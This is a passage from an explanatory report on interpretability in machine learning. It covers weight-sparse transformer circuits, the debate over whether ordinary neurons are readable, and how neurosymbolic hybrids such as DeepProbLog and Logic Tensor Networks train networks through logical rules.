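The study also found small trade-offs within families of models. Adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model improved its accuracy in regression, but left many more terms to read. Symbolic regression did relatively worse as tables grew larger. Longer training did not help, and the researchers suspect that the method's strong bias towards short formulas kept it from using the extra data. But trees optimised to be small predicted almost as well as ordinary trees with far more nodes, so some of the complexity that makes a model hard to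 read adds very little accuracy.

Benchmarks may understate what readable models can achieve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that most benchmarks use fixed datasets, whereas an analyst in a real project looks at the first results, cleans the data and tries again. A strange bump in a plotted curve can reveal a coding error that would go unnoticed in an opaque model. This is plausible, but the benchmarks above do not test it.

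### Reviews and pretrained models

Additive models suit tables, where each column has a meaning of its own, better than text, where the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. In a review, "bad" counts against a product, but "not bad" counts slightly in its favour. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Atrey, Brundage and colleagues compared how well readable and opaque models infer a rating from the text of a review. Performance generally improved as interpretability decreased, although some readable models did better than less readable ones. The researchers devised their own interpretability score, so the exact relationship depends on how they weighted the score's components.

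Even on tables, the comparison may be changing. TabPFN-2.5, which Prior Labs released in November 2025, is a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the missing answers without fitting a new model. Prior Labs reports that, with default settings, it beat XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, on every classification table in its tests with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns.

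That is a vendor's result for its own product. It compares default settings and counts wins without showing how large they were. If the gains hold up, the opaque models in the comparison by Kruschel and colleagues are no longer the strongest available, and the gap on small tables may have reopened. Readable models can also gain some of the improvement. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained models to decide which interactions a GAM should include.

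### Training a language model with few connections

For code and free text, no readable model competes with a large network, so researchers have tried to make the network itself readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the most thorough attempt. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero. They added no rules or other symbols.

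A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each position in the list is called a channel. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons then process each token separately. In an ordinary, dense transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to practically every channel. Many researchers think such networks also store more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. They call this superposition. There is much less room for it when a neuron has only a few connections.

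The models have the same general design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and learn from Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the number of weights kept falls gradually during training. Each update still applies to all the weights, so a connection that was set to zero can return if it becomes useful. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder constraint limits the neurons active at once to about one in four.

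To test whether the result is easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because this determines which operation can follow.

For each task, they then looked for the smallest part of the network that can do it, which they call a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes (neurons, or channels that some component reads or writes) and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. Each node gets an on-off switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current text. Gradient descent sets the switches to minimise a combination of task error and the number of nodes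 left on. An on-off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target loss is normally 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well overall. When the researchers switched off only the nodes in one of the sparse model's circuits, performance on the task collapsed, so the model had no substantial second mechanism for doing it.

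The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to quotation marks of either kind, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. A person can follow the whole computation, much as they could follow a chain of MYCIN's rules.

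Such an understanding can also be used to predict mistakes, as a circuit for closing Python lists shows. The model must output one closing bracket for a flat list and two for a nested one. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head classifies the list as nested if the average exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, one gives 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket, and Gao and colleagues found that it does. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which suggests that a readable model can help explain the behaviour of an unreadable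 one.

These were favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. They interpreted each one by hand, which took about a day. The components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The researchers hope that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task in advance, but they consider that unlikely for the bracket circuit, which has hundreds of such connections. In more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

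### The frontier and its price

For these models, both axes of the trade-off are measured, unlike in DARPA's chart. Capability is measured by how well a model predicts Python code, and interpretability by the average size of its circuits. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse.

Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both capability and interpretability. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. With $L_0$ nonzero weights among $N$ possible positions, specifying the positions takes roughly $L_0\log N$ bits, so a larger $N$ lets the model store more information in the pattern of its connections. The model can therefore become more readable without losing capability, as long as it can be made larger.

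Using sparsity to make language models readable is not yet feasible at the frontier of capability. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, but they doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, it also remains difficult to make sparse models more capable while keeping them interpretable. They hope future sparse models will reach the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights.

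One way around the tradeoff is to train a small sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations, or bridges, between their internal states. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The same procedure worked less well on a second task.

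Small circuits for selected tasks also leave open what the rest of the network does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested individual weights on text from across the training distribution. They removed one weight, recorded which predictions changed, and asked a language model to write short Python functions that describe where this happens, for example "after an opening quotation mark". To check a description $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ applies and calculated

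$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. If removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where $f$ applies brings the loss back to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. A description passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 0.25, and if it applies to at most half of all positions. Otherwise "everywhere" would be a perfect description of every weight.

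The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a description that passed. In the strictest column, a description passes only if its average over ten new text samples is reliably good.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
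| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. By the strictest test, the sparse one has about six times as many describable weights. In the sparse models, the describable share rises to about a quarter among weights with a large effect on the predictions. Sparsity clearly helps, but roughly 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable short description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, which is easier to describe than what it contributes.

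The last row shows why a claim that a network is readable needs a test it could fail. On the text used to write the descriptions, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed interpretable, but almost none of those descriptions held up. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar cases, in which common methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

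### Whether ordinary networks were readable all along

The work on sparse models assumes that ordinary networks are tangled. Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition while at OpenAI. He now thinks that he and others misread it. If he is right, much of the supposed performance loss from making models readable disappears, because nobody would have to retrain a network to read it.

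A famous neuron in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also argues that neurons start with one concept and expand to related ones. A neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think that it detected two unrelated things.

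His most relevant result concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, which engineers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. In this case, a change meant to improve performance also improved readability, the opposite of what the falling line predicts. For Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.)

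Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and he concedes that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

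Goodfire published firmer tests in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents describe each neuron. Using the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is a fairly easy contrast. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations token by token from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

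Those sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models show the same pattern, with smaller increases. In Goodfire's own model, the surviving share is about 18% instead of 7.8% when the count includes an expert that is always active. These measurements don't test whether 90% of neurons have one main job.

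Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, partly support Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for a question about password-cracking software and for one about who wrote a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", since the software is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

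In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test whether neurons are useful in practice. They report that neurons chosen by their readable descriptions steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. These neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. A method built from readable parts can therefore still be somewhat less accurate than one that training optimises directly.

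Other researchers were more sceptical of the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the methods to carry over.

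The evidence suggests that single neurons are easier to read than most researchers believed, and that good performance does not require them to be unreadable. But interpretability also requires a person to follow how the neurons together produce an output. MYCIN's users had trouble with a few hundred rules, even though each rule was readable on its own. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a clear description, a reader would have to combine hundreds of thousands of neurons for every token.

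### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The performance gap between readable and opaque models is smallest for tables with meaningful columns, a moderate number of rows and outcomes that depend partly on chance. On such tables, a good GAM often matches standard opaque models, as we would expect from Rudin's argument that when many models perform about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. The gap is likely to be larger when the answer depends on interactions among many inputs, and pretrained models may have widened it even on ordinary tables. Inferring a rating from a review falls in between, because readable models work but generally lose some accuracy.

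The gap is large for images, speech, open-ended text and code. A single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing by itself, so a separate curve for each would be useless. *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists deep networks for vision that became more interpretable without losing accuracy on difficult benchmarks, but these still use a deep network to turn pixels into features and mainly make the later steps readable. For language, the clearest measurement available comes from sparse transformers, which need at least 100 times as much computation to match the capability of ordinary ones.

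## How does a hybrid join a neural network to written rules?

In most hybrids, a neural network turns images, speech or other raw input into probabilities for a few named intermediate variables, or concepts, such as "red light". A symbolic layer then applies written rules to the concepts to compute the answer. During training, the error on the answer passes back through the rules to the network, so nobody has to label the concepts.

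*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian from a dashcam image. If the two are independent, the rule makes the probability of stopping 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

### Adding two handwritten digits

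The standard demonstration comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). The task is to add the digits shown in two images from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. Each training pair is labeled only with its sum, so an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 share the label 8.

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. The program for this task has two lines. One declares a neural predicate, $\text{digit}(X,N)$, which stands for "image $X$ shows the digit $N$" and takes its probability from the output of a network. The other is an ordinary rule:

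$$\text{addition}(X,Y,Z)\;\leftarrow\;\text{digit}(X,N_1)\;\wedge\;\text{digit}(Y,N_2)\;\wedge\;Z=N_1+N_2$$

Suppose the network reads the first image as a 3 with probability 0.9 or a 5 with probability 0.1, and the second as a 5 with probability 0.8 or a 3 with probability 0.2 (invented numbers). Two combinations add up to 8, so

$$P(\text{sum}=8)=\underbrace{0.9\times0.8}_{3+5}+\underbrace{0.1\times0.2}_{5+3}=0.72+0.02=0.74$$

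The remaining probability goes to 6 (3 + 3, with 0.18) and 10 (5 + 5, with 0.08). In general, if $x$ is the input, $c$ an assignment of values to all the concepts, and $K$ the rules, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{c\,:\,(c,y)\text{ satisfies }K}p(c\mid x)$$

as long as the rules allow exactly one answer for each assignment. An answer that contradicts the rules under every assignment gets a probability of exactly zero.

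Adding the two products is correct because the images cannot show 3 then 5 and also 5 then 3. Other rules have cases that overlap. In a textbook ProbLog program, an alarm goes off if there is a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2). The sum, 0.3, counts the nights with both twice. ProbLog first rewrites the rules as a circuit whose alternatives exclude each other, here "burglary" and "earthquake but no burglary", and obtains 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The result is exact, but the circuit can become very large when there are many concepts. Scallop, a related language that Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) compare with DeepProbLog in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, can save time by keeping only the most probable combinations. If it kept just one in the digit example, the probability of 8 would be 0.72.

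### Training on the sum alone

The loss for this pair is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. It would be zero if the model were certain that the sum is 8. To reduce it, gradient descent needs to know how the probability of 8 depends on each output of the network. The rule supplies these slopes:

| Network output | Current value | Slope of P(sum = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| first image is 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| first image is 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
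| second image is 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| second image is 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The outputs for one image must add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. Moving probability from 5 to 3 helps for the first image, and moving it from 3 to 5 helps for the second. Training therefore makes the network more confident in the reading it already preferred for each image.

A network of this kind computes a raw score for each digit and then rescales the scores into probabilities. The size of the push on a score depends on the slope of the loss with respect to that score. This slope equals $p-q$, where $p$ is the network's current probability for the digit and $q$ is the digit's probability given that the sum is 8. The combination 3 + 5 accounts for 0.72 of the 0.74, so $q$ is 0.973 for both preferred readings. The slope is 0.9 − 0.973 = −0.073 for the first image and 0.8 − 0.973 = −0.173 for the second.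 Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises both scores, and it raises the second more because the network gave that reading a lower probability. If every score moved by exactly the size of its slope, the probability of 8 would rise to about 0.79.

In practice, the training procedure has to change the network's weights, not its scores. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, write the whole calculation as one application of the chain rule:

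$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial P}\;\sum_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i}\;\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is any weight in the network and the $p_i$ are the network's outputs. The logic program computes the middle factor, and standard neural-network software computes the last one. Neither computation depends on how the other works internally, so an engineer can replace the network without changing the rules.

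This works even when the network starts by giving every digit a probability of 0.1, because some sums fit only one pair of digits. A sum of 0 must be 0 + 0, and a sum of 18 must be 9 + 9. A sum of 8 is almost uninformative at first, since nine pairs fit it equally well and it rules out only a 9. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn what a one looks like from a sum of 1, and so on. Some tasks have no such unambiguous examples, and without them a network can learn a wrong grounding, in which a symbol stands for the wrong thing but the answers are still right.

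The rules can have probabilities of their own, which training adjusts along with the network. In one of their examples, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the sums with random numbers from 0 to 18 and added to the program an unknown probability $r$ that a label is random. The model's probability for the label 8 becomes

$$(1-r)\times0.74+\frac{r}{19}$$

With $r$ = 0.2, this is about 0.60. The extra rule helps when a label is wrong. If someone had labelled our pair 17, the plain program would give that label a probability near zero, and the loss would be huge. With the extra rule, the probability cannot fall below 0.2/19, so the loss cannot exceed about 4.6, which limits the damage from one bad label. MYCIN needed overlapping rules to allow for clerical errors. Here a single line allows for errors, and training estimates how often they happen.

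### The explanation

A user who asks why the answer was 8 can see that 8 has a probability of 0.74, with 0.72 coming from reading the images as 3 and 5, and 0.02 from reading them as 5 and 3. This explanation is faithful for the addition step because it lists the operations that produced that probability.

A user can also add information without retraining the network. If they confirm that the second image is a 5, the program gives 8 a probability of 0.9 and 10 a probability of 0.1. After training the digit network on single digits, Manhaeve and colleagues changed the program slightly so that it could add three-digit numbers using the same network. A plain network that sorts pairs of images into the 19 possible sums has no output for 123 + 456 and no part that someone could extract and reuse.

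### Degrees of truth

Probability is one way to make rules work with uncertain concepts. Fuzzy logic, which gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, is another. It computes the truth of a compound statement directly from its parts, so there is no need to go through all the combinations of concepts. The best-known hybrids of this type are Logic Tensor Networks. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, replace the logical words with these formulas:

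| Statement | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not $a$ | $1-a$ |
| $a$ and $b$ | $ab$ |
| $a$ or $b$ | $a+b-ab$ |
| if $a$ then $b$ | $1-a+ab$ |
| there is an $i$ such that $a_i$ | $\left(\frac1n\sum_i a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$ |
| for all $i$, $a_i$ | $1-\left(\frac1n\sum_i(1-a_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$ |

The number $p$ in the last two rows controls how much exceptions matter. If a rule is true to degrees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in three cases, the value of "for all" is 0.70 with $p=1$ and 0.59 with $p=2$. As $p$ grows, the value approaches the worst case, 0.3. A designer who expects the rule to have exceptions can choose a small $p$. MYCIN had no comparable setting for a whole rule base.

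Training adjusts the networks behind the predicates to make the rules and the known facts as true as possible. For example, suppose the rule is "if $x$ is a friend of $y$, then $y$ is a friend of $x$", and a network assigns a truth value of 0.9 to the condition and 0.3 to the conclusion. The rule then has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37. The slope of this value is 0.9 with respect to the conclusion and −0.7 with respect to the condition, so training pushes the conclusion up and pushes the condition down almost as strongly. Either change can satisfy the rule, so data are needed to determine which is right.

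In the digit example, the fuzzy value of "3 and 5, or 5 and 3" is 0.72 + 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.02, or about 0.726. The formula subtracts an overlap even though the two cases cannot both be true. The error is negligible here but not always. If "the light is red" is true to the degree 0.5, then "the light is red or it is not red" gets 0.75, although it is certain, and "red and red" gets 0.25 instead of the 0.5 given to "red".

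The result therefore depends on how someone phrases a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, tried two reasonable ways of expressing in fuzzy logic that exactly one of several outputs must be true. One version had the value 1 whatever the network predicted, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing from either.

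A Logic Tensor Network can still use its rules after training. As Marconato and colleagues describe the procedure, the network takes the most probable value of each concept and then picks the answer that best satisfies the rules. That answer may still break a rule if those values contradict one another.

### A penalty for breaking the rules

Xu and colleagues proposed a different use of logic, the semantic loss. It leaves the network's structure alone and adds a penalty for outputs that are likely to violate a rule $\alpha$:

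$$L^s(\alpha,p)\;\propto\;-\ln\sum_{v\,\text{satisfies}\,\alpha}\;\;\prod_{i\,:\,v_i=1}p_i\prod_{i\,:\,v_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose we set each output to one or zero by tossing a coin that gives one with probability $p_i$. The sum is the probability that the resulting list $v$ satisfies the rule. For example, suppose that exactly one of three outputs should be true and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3. The probability of getting exactly one is 0.392 + 0.042 + 0.072 = 0.506, and the penalty is 0.68. The total loss is the usual loss plus this penalty times a chosen weight. Unlike the fuzzy formulas, the penalty depends only on what the rule means, so two equivalent phrasings always give the same penalty.

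The penalty needs no labels, so it is useful when labels are scarce. Trained on 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones, a simple network reached 78.5% accuracy without the penalty and 98.4% when the penalty pushed it to assign exactly one digit to each image.

Xu and colleagues also tested harder rules. In one task, a network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the rule required the marked segments to form a valid path. The penalty raised the share of outputs on new grids that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%. In another task, a network had to rank four kinds of sushi by a person's preferences, and the penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%. Even with the penalty, about three in ten outputs in the path task and more than four in ten in the ranking task broke the rule used in training, because nothing enforces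 the rule on new inputs.

*Semantic loss* also uses a narrower logical language than DeepProbLog. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that it works with propositional logic, whereas DeepProbLog works with first-order logic. Propositional logic has no variables, so for digit addition it has to cover the 100 pairs of digits separately, while first-order logic needs only the single rule above.

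### Concepts with labels

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues published in 2020, also predicts named concepts first and computes its answer from them. It differs from DeepProbLog in two ways. People label the concepts in the training data, and the step from concepts to answer is usually learned, not written. If $g$ is the network that predicts the concepts and $f$ is the model that turns them into an answer, joint training minimises

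$$\ell\bigl(f(g(x)),\,y\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j\ell\bigl(g_j(x),\,c_j\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ measures error, $c_j$ is the human label for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count relative to the answer.

The small model of Neisseria could serve as $f$. Its sum was −3 plus 2.2 for a negative gram stain and 2.2 for a round shape. Suppose that, for one microscope slide, a network outputs 0.95 for "gram-negative" and 0.90 for "round". The sum is −3 + 2.09 + 1.98 = 1.07, and the probability of Neisseria is 74%. If a technician sees that the stain is positive, they can set the first concept to 0 without knowing anything about the model's weights, and the probability drops to 27%.

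Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, consider this approach a good way to tie concepts to their intended meanings, but note that someone must choose the concepts and usually label them too. Later versions use pretrained language and vision models to label the concepts instead, and may inherit those models' errors. Labels don't fully secure the intended meanings, because predicted concepts can leak, meaning their exact values carry information that the concepts' names don't cover.

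Whether a concept bottleneck model is a hybrid depends on $f$. If $f$ is a set of explicit rules, the model is clearly a hybrid. If $f$ is another deep network, the only readable part is the list of concepts.

### Reasoners without a gradient

All the methods so far need a gradient, so that a small change in a concept's probability produces a small change in the loss. Many of the strongest symbolic programs, such as schedulers and theorem provers, don't have one. They return one definite answer, which usually stays the same when the inputs change slightly. Marra and colleagues list the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the common misconceptions about hybrids. Only the network needs gradients, and there are several ways to give it a training target without differentiating the symbolic part.

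Abductive learning works backwards from the correct answer. (Abduction is reasoning from an observation to the facts that would explain it.) If $\bar c$ is the network's best guess at the concepts, the method looks for the closest assignment that the rules allow, given the true answer $y$:

$$\hat c=\arg\min_{c'}\;d(\bar c,c')\quad\text{such that }(c',y)\text{ satisfies }K$$

Then it trains the network on $\hat c$ as if a person had supplied those labels. Suppose the network now gives the second image a probability of only 0.6 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 5, while the first is still a 3 with probability 0.9 or a 5 with 0.1. Its best guess is 3 and 3, which adds up to 6, but the label is 8. Changing either digit to a 5 corrects the sum. If the distance $d$ only counts changed digits, the two repairs tie. If $d$ also takes the network's probabilities into account, 3 and 5 is the better repair,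 with a joint probability of 0.36 against 0.06 for 5 and 3, and the network is trained to read the second image as a 5.

The reasoner only has to find assignments that fit, so it can be any program, and the rules keep their exact meaning. However, the method commits to a single repair, so if an early guess is wrong but consistent with the label, the network trains on it and becomes more confident in the mistake. Marconato and colleagues report that abductive learning and Logic Tensor Networks get stuck in poor solutions more easily than the probabilistic methods.

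Expectation-maximisation instead gives each assignment that fits the label a share in proportion to its probability, here 0.36/0.42 = 86% for 3 and 5 and 14% for 5 and 3, and trains the network towards those shares. Then it recomputes the shares with the improved network and repeats. In the original example, the share for 3 and 5 is 0.72/0.74 = 0.973, the same value as $q$ in the gradient. The two match because, as Marra and colleagues note, a recent method of this type called EM-NeSy produces the same gradient as training through the rules when the calculation is exact. Its advantage is that the shares can come from any inference engine, including an approximate one, although an approximation changes what the network learns.

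Other methods call the solver repeatedly with slightly altered inputs and use the differences between its solutions in place of the slope. This works with almost any solver but requires extra calls at every training step.

### Whether the rules survive training

The word "neurosymbolic" covers all of these designs. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, for example, includes any method that uses well-defined symbols directly in learning or in inference, meaning the use of the trained model. That boundary is sensible for a survey, but whether the symbols are used in learning or in inference matters a great deal to someone who has to rely on the system.

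Digit addition shows why. Suppose an engineer trains a network with three outputs, one for each digit and one for the sum, and uses the semantic loss to keep them consistent. In the formulation of Marconato and colleagues, the penalty for our pair of images is −ln 0.74, the same loss that DeepProbLog uses, and it pushes the digit outputs in the same direction. After training, the two systems may recognise digits equally well. But DeepProbLog computes the sum from the digits, whereas the other network computes it directly from the pixels. The other network can therefore output a 3, a 5 and a sum of 9, and if a user corrects the 5 to a 3, the sum does not change.

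Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, builds this into a definition. A readable intermediate value counts only if the rest of the computation depends on it, so that changing the value changes what follows. By this definition, the digits in DeepProbLog are part of the explanation, while the digits in the network with the penalty are a second prediction made alongside the first.

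| Design | What the rules do in training | What produces the answer in use | Can a user inspect the rule step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | connect concepts to the answer's probability | rules applied to the concepts | yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks | supply a degree of truth to maximise | the answer that best fits the rules | yes, though the answer may break a rule |
| Abductive learning | supply corrected concept labels | rules applied to the concepts | yes |
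| Concept bottleneck model | nothing, since people label the concepts | a learned model applied to the concepts | the concepts, and the last step if it is simple |
| Semantic loss | supply a penalty | the network alone | no |

A rule used only as a penalty remains in the network only as an influence on thousands of weights. The system keeps no record of whether the rule applied to a given case, or of which condition failed when the answer is wrong. A user who knows the rule can predict the outputs somewhat better, because more of them obey it, but the grid experiment indicates how far to trust such a prediction. How the network reached an output is about as hard to follow as it was without the rule.

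Engineers have practical reasons to accept this. A network trained with a penalty runs at its normal speed, and the engineer can delete the circuit that encodes the rules to save memory. The written rule still exists, so someone can add it back later. DomiKnowS, the third system in the comparison by Sinha and colleagues, mainly uses constraints to train networks, but it can also apply them at prediction time by passing the network's probabilities to an optimisation program, which picks the most probable combination of outputs that satisfies every constraint. With that option switched on, three outputs of 3, 5 and 9 cannot occur. The name of the training method is therefore not enough to tell whether symbols remain in the deployed system.

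### The part that the rules do not explain

Even when the rules survive, they explain only what happens after the network has assigned its probabilities. In the digit example, a network with about 44,000 weights gave a probability of 0.8 that the second image was a 5. A user can see that number, disagree with it and overrule it, but the trace gives no reason for it. Marra and colleagues make the general point that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the neural part produced its symbols.

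How serious this is depends on where the difficulty of the task lies. In digit addition, almost all of it lies in reading the handwriting, and the trace covers only the sum, such as 3 + 5 = 8, which needs no explanation. Digit addition is therefore good for showing how the training works but a rather poor example of a useful explanation. If a network instead reads a handful of values from a medical form and dozens of treatment rules then apply, the trace covers most of what could go wrong and most of what a doctor would want to question.

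A designer can also shorten the opaque stretches by adding more readable points between input and output. Yang gives the example of NLProlog, whose proofs consist of separate steps with named predicates. A network scores how similar two pieces of text are within each step. That score is opaque, but a reader can check the steps one at a time and find the one that went wrong. Marra and colleagues suggest studying the network itself with the tools researchers use on ordinary networks, such as circuit tracing. Those tools have the same limits in a hybrid, although a digit reader with 44,000 weights has far less to trace than a language model.

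## Can a hybrid learn readable rules from noisy data?

DeepProbLog and most of the other hybrids described so far need a person to write the rules, which was the bottleneck for MYCIN and Cyc. Inductive logic programming, a field that dates from the early 1990s, develops programs that learn rules from examples. The rules are readable, but the classical programs were designed for data in which every label is correct. Hybrids can avoid this limitation by learning the rules with gradient descent, as a neural network learns its weights.

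### Why one wrong label is enough

A classical rule learner takes a set of background facts $B$, a set of positive examples $P$ and a set of negative examples $N$. It looks for rules $R$ from which, together with the facts, every positive example follows and no negative example does:

$$B,R\models\gamma\ \text{ for every }\gamma\in P,\qquad B,R\not\models\gamma\ \text{ for every }\gamma\in N$$

Suppose the facts list which number comes after which, from 0 to 10, and the examples list which of these numbers are even. One solution, with the arrow read as "if", is:

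$$\begin{aligned}\text{even}(X)&\leftarrow\text{zero}(X)\\ \text{even}(X)&\leftarrow\text{even}(Y)\wedge\text{plus2}(Y,X)\\ \text{plus2}(X,Y)&\leftarrow\text{next}(X,Z)\wedge\text{next}(Z,Y)\end{aligned}$$

The learner had to invent the relation "plus2" because the examples don't mention it. The rules also work for numbers far above 10.

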